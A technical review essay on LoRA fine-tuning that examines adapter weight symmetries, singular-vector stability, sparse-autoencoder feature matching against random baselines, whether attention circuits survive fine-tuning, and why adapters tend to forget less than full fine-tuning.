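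The 64 columns of B in a rank-64 adapter are only one of infinitely many sets of steering directions that describe the same adapter, so interpreting them one at a time can mislead. For any invertible matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged. In a rank-one adapter, this can change only the length and sign of the direction. At higher ranks, the individual columns can change, but the space they span and the singular vectors of BA do not depend on G. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) therefore compares adapters by the spaces that the columns span.

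Measuring importance by gradient size has a similar weakness, because a gradient can depend on an arbitrary choice of units as well as on what a component does. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves its attention scores unchanged, but makes the gradient for the query weights 10 times smaller and the gradient for the key weights 10 times larger. Kim rewrote a sentiment classifier in this way without changing its predictions, then used gradient size to choose 22 attention heads to remove from each version. The two sets differed in four heads. One pruned model classified 94.84% of examples correctly and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. This was the largest difference in 14 such tests.

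The original network has symmetries too, since renumbering its hidden units changes the weights but not the function, as Zhao and Walters (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, illustrate in their survey. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x), where semicolons separate the rows of each matrix:

W₁ = [1 0; 0 1], W₂ = [1.01 0; 0 1]

Let the outputs be scores for two positions in a text, and suppose the next layer copies information only from the position with the higher score, as a sharply focused attention head nearly does. If both inputs are 1, the scores are 1.01 and 1, so the next layer copies from the first position. Swapping the hidden units gives

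W₁ = [0 1; 1 0], W₂ = [0 1.01; 1 0]

Renumbering the units changes W₂ by a matrix of norm 2.01, which is larger than the norm of W₂ itself (1.42), yet the network gives the same output for every input. Lowering the 1.01 in the original matrices to 0.99 is a change of norm 0.02, about a hundredth as large, but it makes the next layer copy from the second position, so the model uses different information. Each change has rank one in every matrix it affects, so rank-one adapters could make either of them.

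Similar weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having the same mechanism. That they aren't necessary matters most for networks trained separately. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks trained on the same data from different starting points end up with very different weights but express similar functions. Fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder a network's units, so a large weight change during fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the mechanism changed. For adapters, the more serious risk is taking a small update as proof that the mechanism survived.

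For a given input, an adapter can change a layer's output by at most the update strength times the input's length, so a very low update strength rules out a strong new response in that layer. But a later layer may turn a slight difference into a different choice, as in the example, and finding out whether it does requires running the model.

### Singular vectors that turn easily

Comparing singular vectors avoids some of these problems, since they do not depend on how one splits the update into B and A. As the 100-dimensional example showed, however, a small update can mix them when singular values are close together. Vu (2010), in *Singular vectors under random perturbation*, gives a two-dimensional case. Compare

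[1+ε 0; 0 1−ε] and [1 ε; ε 1]

where ε is a small positive number. Both matrices have singular values 1+ε and 1−ε. The singular vectors of the first lie along the coordinate axes, and those of the second lie along the diagonals, 45 degrees away, no matter how small ε is. With ε = 0.001, the two matrices' outputs for an input of length 1 never differ by more than about 0.0014.

If two singular vectors rotate by 45 degrees, each new vector has a cosine of 0.71 with its original, so neither would count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. But if five singular values were nearly equal, a tiny update could produce a new singular vector with equal components along all five old ones. Its cosine with each would be 1/√5, or 0.45, so it would count as an intruder even though the layer computed almost the same thing as before. Anyone counting intruders should therefore also check how much the layer's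 output has changed.

Wedin's theorem limits how far an update can turn a matrix's singular vectors. In Vu's version, the sine of the angle between the old and new top vectors is at most a constant times the update strength divided by the gap between the two largest singular values. The limit is useful only if the update is small compared with the gap. Xie and Alanwar planned to rely on a guarantee of this kind if the update strength was less than half the relevant gap in at least 30% of layers. The condition held in none of their 9,840 scans, because the gaps between the largest singular values of real weight matrices were far too small.

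The vectors may not have turned despite this failure, because Wedin's theorem covers the worst case. Vu proved that random changes to a low-rank matrix usually turn its top singular vector much less than that. The scans also include the rank-256 OLMo-2 adapter, which had no intruders. Still, a small update does not guarantee that the pretrained singular vectors stayed in place, so one has to measure them. Where several singular values are close together, comparing the space their vectors span makes more sense than matching the vectors individually.

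### New features or random directions?

Some researchers compare activations instead of weights, which tests more directly what the model computes. But comparisons between high-dimensional directions need a baseline, as Prasanth K's study of the open model Gemma-2-9B, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), shows. Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 10,000 instruction-following examples, subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's at six layers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and reconstructs each activation by combining only a few of them.

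Each new dictionary had 16,384 directions, as did the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders trained on the base model. For each new direction, Prasanth K found the most similar one in Gemma Scope. The cosine similarity of these best matches averaged about 0.071, and only 0.01% to 0.02% of the new directions had a match above 0.7. Prasanth K took the expected similarity for random directions to be about zero and concluded that the adapters' features were largely separate from the base model's.

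Zero is the right average for a single random pair, but the study reports the best of 16,384 comparisons. Gemma's activations have 3,584 dimensions. As Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, showed, the cosine between two random directions in so many dimensions is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about

1/√3,584 = 0.0167

A normally distributed number is more than 3.93 standard deviations above its mean about once in 23,600 draws. In 16,384 draws, the chance that at least one exceeds this level is about one half. The median best match for a random direction is therefore about

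3.93 × 0.0167 = 0.066

In the conditions that Prasanth K lists, the median best match was between 0.0655 and 0.0671, so a typical direction matched the base dictionary no better or worse than a random one would. The mean was only slightly higher, because a small minority of directions matched much better.

The study's second measure needs a similar correction. Principal angles describe the relative orientation of two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Prasanth K compared the 256 leading directions of each dictionary, found an average angle of 73.7 degrees with none below 20 degrees, and read this as confirmation that the two subspaces were separate.

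For random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of these angles is 256/3,584, or 1/14, which corresponds to an angle of 74.5 degrees. A theorem in Aubrun (2021), *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, implies that the angles range from about 59 to 90 degrees, with a mean of 76.6. Random subspaces would therefore also have no angles below 20 degrees, and the measured subspaces were slightly closer together than random ones would be.

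In a robustness check, Prasanth K reports that the average angle stayed within two degrees as the number of leading directions varied from 64 to 512. The average angle between random subspaces would fall from about 83.5 degrees with 64 directions to 70.5 with 512. An average near 74 degrees with only 64 directions would therefore mean that the leading parts of the two dictionaries overlap much more than random subspaces do.

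The reconstruction results are stronger evidence that the adapters produced regular changes, because the autoencoders trained on the differences generalised to new text. On examples that Prasanth K had kept out of training, they reconstructed the differences with a relative error of 0.34 to 0.65, where 1 is the error from always predicting zero. The Gemma Scope autoencoders did worse than predicting zero, with errors of 1.13 to 2.46.

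It is less clear that the base model lacked this structure. An autoencoder trained on whole activations has offsets and thresholds suited to them, so it may reconstruct differences badly even if its dictionary contains the right directions. The errors were largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest, as one would expect if a fixed offset contributed to them. A fairer test would find the sparse combination of the base dictionary's directions that best fits each difference. Training autoencoders on the effects of another small disturbance to the model would also help show whether adapters are unusual.

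Prasanth K also treats the difference in activations as exactly what the adapter adds, BAx. That holds for the immediate output of one adapted matrix when its input is unchanged. After several layers, the difference also includes changes in the frozen layers' outputs caused by their changed inputs, so some of the supposedly new features may come from the base model's mechanisms.

Different random seeds are unlikely to explain the lack of matches in Prasanth K's study. Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features just because they start from different seeds, and Prasanth K did not compare two autoencoders for the base model. Other studies provide a rough comparison. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained from two seeds shared 42% of features in a small Pythia model and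 30% in Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used dictionaries of 16,384 directions on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. All these figures are far above the 0.02% in Prasanth K's study.

The amount of training might partly explain the poor match. Prasanth K trained on about one million token vectors, while Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia autoencoders on 8 billion tokens and found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds. Rarely active features could have stayed close to their random starting directions, which would also explain why the median match was so close to chance. Features that don't reappear can still reflect something stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that such features together spanned largely the same subspace in every run, so the autoencoders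 had used different axes for that subspace, much as different choices of G describe the same adapter.

The most important limitation, which Prasanth K acknowledges, is that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, even though training had roughly halved the loss. There was therefore no change in behaviour to trace back to the new directions, and no way to test whether steering along them mattered. Circuit studies, by contrast, start from a behaviour and intervene on the components that might produce it.

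## Whether circuits survive fine-tuning

To find a circuit, researchers change activations inside a running model and measure how the output changes. A common method, activation patching, uses two similar prompts with different right answers. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 0.1 after "The key to the cabinet". Researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace one attention head's output with the output that head produced on the second. If the probability of "are" drops to 0.3, the head carries much of the information about number, whereas a drop to only 0.88 means it hardly matters. Path patching tests connections in the same way, changing only what one component passes to another.

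Testing every component or connection this way takes a separate run for each, so many studies instead estimate all the effects at once, usually by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, this method multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the model's score, averaged over several points between the two inputs.

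Researchers then neutralise everything outside the proposed circuit, for example by fixing the other heads' outputs at their averages. Faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the full model's. If the base model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly and its circuit alone answers 76, faithfulness is 76/80, or 0.95. If the full model answers 96 after fine-tuning and the same circuit answers 84, faithfulness is 84/96, or 0.88. It is this high even though the circuit accounts for only half of the 16-answer gain, because it would have been 76/96, or 0.79, if the circuit had not improved at all.

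### Tracking objects in boxes

Prakash and colleagues used this measure in the first direct test of whether an established language model's circuit survives fine-tuning. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and end with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box F contains the". Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

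In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group gathers information about the part of the text where the box first appears. Another works out the position of the object, and a third passes that position to the end of the prompt. There, 40 "value fetcher" heads use the position to find the object and copy it. The researchers identified these roles by swapping activations between prompts. For example, patching in the position heads' activations from a prompt whose answer is its third object makes the model name the third object in the original list.

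They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna was trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat on the same synthetic arithmetic problems. Only Goat used LoRA. FLoat was fully fine-tuned, so the two form a matched pair. The table also includes the circuits the researchers later found directly in Goat and FLoat.

| Model | Full model (% correct) | Llama's circuit | Faithfulness of Llama's circuit | Goat's circuit | FLoat's circuit |
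|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 1.00 | 77 | 69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 0.97 | 76 | 70 |
| Goat-7B (LoRA) | 82 | 73 | 0.89 | 81 | 76 |
| FLoat-7B (full fine-tuning) | 82 | 72 | 0.88 | 79 | 82 |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right, so these 72 heads still matter in all three models. Vicuna's faithfulness of 0.97 is little evidence about how fine-tuning improves a mechanism, because Vicuna was barely better than Llama at the task. In Goat and FLoat, a circuit that had not improved would have had a faithfulness of 0.80. The old circuit accounts for 7 of the 16 percentage points Goat gained and 6 of the 16 FLoat gained.

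The scores of Goat and FLoat differed by one point, well within the sampling error for 500 prompts. This is evidence against the idea that circuits survive because the update is low-rank. Full fine-tuning could have changed every weight, yet it left the old circuit about as useful as LoRA did. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and one task, and other training settings might have produced a larger difference.

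### Added heads or stronger ones?

When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, in the same four groups. They describe both circuits as approximately containing Llama's. By their own counts, each includes 54 of Llama's 72 heads, or three quarters. (Some heads belong to two groups and count in both.)

At least part of what looks like fine-tuning supplementing the mechanism is amplification of heads that were too weak to make Llama's initial list. The size of the circuits was partly the researchers' choice, because path patching ranks heads but sets no cutoff. They started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each of the other two models, then pruned. The table also shows that Goat's circuit scored 77% in the original Llama, well above both Llama's own circuit and the full model, so many of the heads that Goat's circuit added must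 already have been useful for the task.

The original heads kept their roles after fine-tuning, and the value fetchers became better at retrieving the right object. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the added heads also do exactly the same jobs, but their counts are less clear-cut. In Llama, 14 of the 20 heads that detect position and 5 of the 7 that transmit it measurably carried position information. In Goat, 18 of 40 and 15 of 28 did. The role of the group that gathers information about the text, which has 39 heads in Goat, remains unclear in every model.

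To locate the improvement, "Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" replaced the outputs of heads in Llama with those of the same heads in a fine-tuned model, Goat or FLoat, on the same prompt. Replacing only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Llama can therefore read the fine-tuned heads' outputs, but this result doesn't show where the improvement began, because the value fetchers come last and their outputs already reflect everything the fine-tuned model did earlier. Replacing the outputs of the heads that transmit position also helped considerably. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism, because Llama's own value fetchers then had to use another model's position signal.

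None of these circuits is complete. The full FLoat model still answered 51% of prompts correctly with all 68 value fetchers removed, and Goat answered 41% correctly without its value fetchers. Either the circuits omit some heads that do the same job, or backup heads take over when the usual ones are missing.

Amplification is easier to see in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, in which Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 on a task it could already do. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should answer "Rebecca". They measured the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one. After three passes through the data, the margin had risen from about 3.5 to 11.6, and the heads in the original circuit could produce about 9.3 of it by themselves. After 100 passes it was 26.8, of which the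 original heads could produce 26.2. Some new heads joined the circuit, but they duplicated the work of existing heads, and one former backup head took on the main job.

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) provides a clearer example of supplementing, since the adapted model relied both on heads it already used and on others that took on a new role. The study used LoRA to train models to follow chains of linked lines. In the original models, certain heads read the line one link back, and with the adapter other heads began to read further back. On 16-line problems, the adapted Qwen3-8B chose correctly 89% of the time. Removing ten of the one-link heads cut this to 53%, compared with 83% after removing ten random heads from the same layers. Removing eight of the heads that read further back cut it to 65%, while removing eight random heads made no difference.

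### Learning arithmetic

All these models could already do the task reasonably well before fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* instead chose tasks that the base models did badly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Pythia-1.4B, the main model, got 46.9% of sums right with numbers up to 100 and 9.9% with numbers up to 500. Rank-32 adapters raised these scores to 97.4% and 69.7%.

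The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit at the start of training and at ten later checkpoints, keeping the highest-scoring 5% of edges. Faithfulness was above 70% throughout and mostly above 80%. They counted how many nodes and edges changed between each checkpoint and the next, as a share of the number in the initial circuit. On average, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. The changes became smaller as accuracy improved. Adapters on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing components.

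Suppose a circuit sends component A's output to C and B's to D. If fine-tuning makes A feed D and B feed C instead, the circuit has been rerouted, and it keeps all of its nodes but none of its edges. However, edges should usually change faster than nodes even without rerouting, because a component has many edges and leaves a circuit built from edges only when it loses all of them.

Some of the changes may also be noise in the search. An edge just above the 5% cut-off can fall below it after a tiny change in score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the circuit recovered from a single model depends on which examples are sampled, and that larger models have less stable circuits. This could help explain why OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models, had the most changes.

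*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied how a number in the prompt biases a model's numerical estimates, again keeping the top 5% of edges. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared 64% to 66% of these edges, but circuits for low and high numbers within one model shared only 66% to 71%. The base and tuned circuits therefore differed only slightly more than circuits for two versions of the same task. The arithmetic study tested how its circuits responded to altered data but did not subtract this variation from the changes during training.

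It is also unclear what mechanism fine-tuning could have preserved. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes. When the base model gets nine in ten sums wrong, its circuit mostly explains how it produces wrong answers. If the circuit is different after training, the model may have learned a new ability rather than rerouted an existing one.

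### Giving more rank to the layers that change

The arithmetic study introduced CircuitLoRA, which applies the study's findings by giving higher rank to the five layers whose edges changed most. The table compares it with ordinary LoRA and with a control that gives the higher rank to five random layers.

| Method | Trained parameters | Sums up to 300 (%) | Multiplication and division (%) | Sequences (%) | Common multiples (%) | Functions (%) |
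|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| Random layers, rank 8 or 32 | 0.72% | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
| CircuitLoRA, rank 8 or 32 | 0.72% | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.2 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 100.0 |

CircuitLoRA did about as well as rank-32 LoRA with fewer than half as many trained parameters. Its advantage over rank-16 LoRA was largest on sequences, at 8.8 points, but on that task its five chosen layers had twice the learning rate of ordinary LoRA. On multiplication and common multiples, where those layers had no higher learning rate than the rank-16 adapter, the gains were 0.5 and 1.4 points. The paper does not list the learning rates for the random-layer control. If that control had the same higher rates, the comparison with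 it would favour the circuit explanation.

CircuitLoRA also requires fine-tuning the model once beforehand, because it depends on knowing which edges will change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating by Old Maps* that this first run can be essential. When they trained only 800 components of Mistral-7B, choosing them from the arithmetic circuit found before fine-tuning worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them from a circuit found after fine-tuning worked much better.

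Whole layers may be easier to choose in advance. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026) ranked the layers of an unadapted model by how much switching off their attention or MLP outputs changed its predictions. Across five adapter configurations, these rankings correlated with the layers' importance after training at 0.63 to 0.89. On commonsense questions, rank-16 adapters on the top 8 of 28 layers averaged 59.1%, compared with 56.9% for adapters on every layer. Part of the correlation may come from layers that matter for any task, since the first three layers were among the most important on all four datasets.

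### Why both findings can be right

The entity-tracking and arithmetic studies tested different situations, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether fine-tuning preserves circuits. Llama could already track objects, and the training data for Goat and FLoat contained no boxes, whereas Pythia could barely do the larger sums and was trained directly on them. Direct training alone probably does not explain the difference, because Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on the task they tested, and fine-tuning mostly strengthened the heads the model already used.

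Results from Chen and colleagues support the idea that starting ability matters. They fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and added up the changes in every edge's causal effect. Circuits changed less on tasks that a model had already mastered. The changes were larger in attention layers than in MLP layers. But on a pronoun task where accuracy was already above 85%, training replaced many of the important components.

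The two studies also used different tests of whether a circuit had stayed the same. Prakash and colleagues kept or neutralised whole heads and left all the connections among the 72 heads intact, so a circuit could score highly even if those connections had changed. Their search in Goat found that the four groups fed into each other as they did in Llama, which is evidence against large-scale rerouting but does not rule out changes to individual connections within that overall pattern.

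They also counted every MLP layer as part of the circuit, so their test could not detect changes in those layers. These changes may matter even when the MLP weights stay frozen. Zuo and colleagues found that the MLP layers carried about 58% of the measured effect when only attention had adapters.

The arithmetic study, by contrast, compared individual connections but did not run the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model or test whether particular heads had kept their roles. Its results make rerouting plausible but do not establish it, because a model could replace many connections and still detect, transmit and use the same information in the same order.

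An adapter can shrink a circuit even when it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed the least important edges and trained an adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through those that remained. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average about eight times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unadapted model. The same procedure without an adapter produced larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so the adapters caused most of the reduction.

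These circuits had changed greatly by edge count. But in the median case, the original model's ordinary circuit already contained all the edges of the condensed one, and the condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts. This is closer to amplifying part of a mechanism than to rerouting it. Senthil Kumar also found that ordinary LoRA training roughly halved the size of the circuits, whereas the circuits in Goat and FLoat were more than twice as large as Llama's. Circuit size depends so much on the task and the search method that a change in size alone is not enough to tell which of the three outcomes occurred.

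### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

Few circuit studies compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data. For example, Chen and colleagues used only full fine-tuning, and Zuo and colleagues used only LoRA. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares the two methods, but it measures a persona direction rather than a circuit.

The arithmetic study includes one such comparison. Circuits stabilised in much the same way under both methods. Edges changed more than nodes in both, so this pattern is not specific to adapters. However, the study does not report how many edges the two final circuits shared, and two models can change by the same amount but end up with different circuits.

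Prakash and colleagues listed every head in the Goat and FLoat circuits, so these two can be compared more closely. Each circuit has 121 heads that are not in Llama's, and the two share 69 of these, compared with about ten if the heads were chosen at random from the same layers. Each circuit also works well in the other model, with a faithfulness of 0.96 for Goat's circuit in FLoat and 0.93 for FLoat's in Goat. LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore recruited many of the same heads for a task that neither model was trained on. Low rank might explain why the other 52 heads in each circuit differ, but two LoRA runs with different random seeds might differ just as much, and the study had only one model of each kind.

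## Why adapters usually forget less, and when they forget more

LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but this does not by itself show that adapters preserve the model's existing mechanisms. An adapter that left those mechanisms alone should cause little forgetting, but a weaker update, or a layer that the adapter never touches, could produce the same result.

### LoRA learns less and forgets less

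Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using either continued pretraining or instruction fine-tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Instruction fine-tuning used questions and answers totalling 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, repeated up to 16 times. The adapters had rank 16, 64 or 256, with α = 2r, and covered every attention and MLP matrix. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

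"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning with Python programming problems (HumanEval) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). It measured forgetting with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would average about 33%.

| Training | New task, LoRA (%) | New task, full (%) | Old tasks, LoRA (%) | Old tasks, full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
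| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Code, instructions | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the old-task score for code instructions, which is for rank 64. The new-task scores are the best each method reached, while the old-task scores mostly come from late in training, so the scores in a row do not always come from the same model.

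LoRA retained much more than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but hardly more when trained on mathematics. In continued pretraining, it also learned much less. On code, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning on 4 billion. Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

A model that changes less tends to forget less, so Biderman and colleagues also compared forgetting at equal levels of learning. On code instructions, the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, did not have this effect. On mathematics, however, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues later found that LoRA could forget less than full fine-tuning even when both reached the same accuracy, so learning less cannot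 fully explain why LoRA forgets less.

The effect of rank is less consistent in other studies. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, varied rank across reasoning and recall datasets and found that forgetting depended on the task. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning at some ranks, particularly on reasoning. In *GAIN* (2026), adapters on one attention matrix per layer produced forgetting of 12.2% at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16. Adapting all four attention matrices raised forgetting more, to 21.6% at rank 8 and 27.4% at rank 16.

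### How many directions full fine-tuning changes

To find out why LoRA learned less, Biderman and colleagues examined the updates that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code. They counted the singular directions needed to account for 90% of each update's squared norm. After 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. It was higher in MLP layers than in attention layers.

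The new task may not need all the directions in the full fine-tuning update, because much of the update could be noise that contributes little to the task. In the attention matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined most closely, the update's singular values fell off about as slowly as those of the pretrained matrix, which needs roughly 2,000 of its 4,096 directions to capture 90% of its variance. A matrix of pure random noise would need about 2,100. The researchers accept that a low-rank solution may exist even though full fine-tuning does not find it, and that instruction fine-tuning might produce lower-rank updates.

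A later measurement suggests that full fine-tuning also produces high-rank updates outside continued pretraining. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) fully fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to follow multi-step procedures in a travel setting. The updates had an average effective rank of 888, and even the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 42.5% of their squared norm. If many directions in a full update disturb old tasks without helping the new one, full fine-tuning would cause more forgetting than LoRA for the same amount learned. Nobody has tested this directly, but one could keep only the strongest directions of a full fine-tuning update and check whether forgetting falls faster than new-task performance.

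### Strong new directions

Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute forgetting in LoRA to intruder dimensions, since weakening these dimensions reduced forgetting. Intruders may explain why some adapters forget more than others. Fixing α at 8 produced more intruders and more forgetting than setting α = 2r, with about the same accuracy on the new task. Intruders may also explain why LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning over the paper's sequence of six tasks. They cannot explain why full fine-tuning usually forgets more, because it rarely produces them.

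If strong new directions cause forgetting, then of two adapters with the same accuracy and overall norm, the one that concentrates its update in fewer directions should forget more. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) provides some support. It added a penalty that made adapters spread their updates over more directions, which lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text at ranks of 16 and above. But the penalty could also have changed the size of the updates.

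Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, limited the strong directions more directly. They capped an adapter's singular values at a chosen percentile of the pretrained matrix's singular values, and found that the model forgot less. But a cap makes the update smaller as well as more even, so the result doesn't show which change reduced forgetting. Their theoretical argument relates forgetting to the update's overall norm, which can be equally large whether the update is concentrated or spread out, so it doesn't single out strong directions either.

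*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) found signs of a threshold in the norm of the update, using a simplified model of attention. This resembles the sharp rise in perplexity that Xie and Alanwar saw as they strengthened adapters, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a few strong directions or the overall size of the update. Xie and Alanwar matched norms in one test, but compared different layers. A better test would train concentrated and spread-out updates in the same layers, with equal norms and equal accuracy on the new task.

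### The angle between tasks

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that forgetting depends on how the new task relates to the old one. The gradients a model receives while learning a task span a subspace of all possible weight changes. Let θ be the smallest angle between the subspaces of two successive tasks. Steele's bound on forgetting is

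F ≤ a(1 − cos²θ) + b

where a increases with the learning rate and the squared norm of the update, and b covers other causes. The term in brackets is 0 when the subspaces share a direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

This formula allows the most forgetting when tasks are perpendicular, although one would expect them to interfere least. To first order, an update changes the old task's loss by the dot product of the update and that task's gradient, which is zero when they are perpendicular. A second-order term remains at every angle. In Steele's derivation, adding the two terms gives a bound that falls as θ grows, but the last step replaces it with one that rises. That step works only if b is large enough to cover all the forgetting possible at θ = 0, yet the fitted b in the artificial experiments was −0.07. Steele describes the formula as a bound whose form comes partly from experiment,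 and suggests that it rises because more distinct tasks were also easier to forget.

The formula fitted the artificial tasks closely, with a correlation of 0.994. On real images, where a model learned ten groups of classes in turn, the correlation between separation and forgetting was −0.507, so more separate tasks tended to interfere less. Steele attributes the negative correlation to differences in task difficulty and reports a positive correlation in six of seven layers when the layers are analysed separately. With only 8 to 10 pairs of tasks, neither result is precise.

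Steele's most distinctive prediction is that rank hardly matters when the angle is large. The argument assumes that the adapter's gradients then have an effective rank close to a constant c, whatever its nominal rank r:

effective rank = min(r, c/(1 − cos θ))

Steele observed this saturation but did not prove it. The measured effective rank averaged 1.3 for rank-16 adapters. If c is about 1, the formula gives an effective rank of 2 at 60 degrees, the average angle in the image experiment. Adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16 should then have forgotten equally. Instead, they lost 8.6, 13.5 and 12.7 points of accuracy, respectively. On a sequence of five language tasks, they lost 8.8, 11.1 and 10.8 points. Forgetting varied by less than 1% only on the artificial tasks.

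The real experiments also fixed α at 16, so the scaling factor fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose from 4 to 16, which could have hidden part of the effect of rank. An effective rank near 1 is also not typical of trained adapters. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* reports an effective rank of about 67 for a rank-128 adapter, although that figure is for the adapter's weights and Steele's is for gradients.

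Steele suggests that Biderman and colleagues found an effect of rank because instruction-tuning tasks are similar, which puts them at small angles to each other. This is possible, but checking it would require measuring the angles in their models. Steele also compared ordinary LoRA with O-LoRA, a method that tries to keep successive tasks perpendicular, and found no significant difference in forgetting (13.5 points against 12.9). The average angle was almost the same with both methods (1.05 and 1.06 radians), so the comparison barely tests whether changing the angle would help.

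A more exact theory gives different predictions about rank and similarity. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for a two-layer network that learns one artificial task by ordinary training and a second with LoRA. Increasing the rank helped with the second task only until the adapter could represent all the features that task needed, but forgetting kept growing with rank. If the network had not yet developed specialised features for the first task, interference was greatest when the tasks were moderately similar. A bound that only rises or only falls with the angle would not capture this peak.

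One test of the angle account would be to train the same adapter on new tasks of equal difficulty at different angles to an old task, keeping the updates equally large. Repeating this at several ranks, with the scaling adjusted to keep the update strength constant, would show whether rank stops affecting forgetting at large angles.

### The output layer

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, locate much of the forgetting in a part of the model that ordinary adapters leave frozen. A language model's output layer has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the model's final activations h gives the token's score, which determines its probability p. When another token is the right answer, the gradient for this row is

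p × h

so training moves the row away from h. If a token never appears in the new data, nothing ever pushes its row back. A model trained only on Korean text, for example, keeps lowering the scores of many English words.

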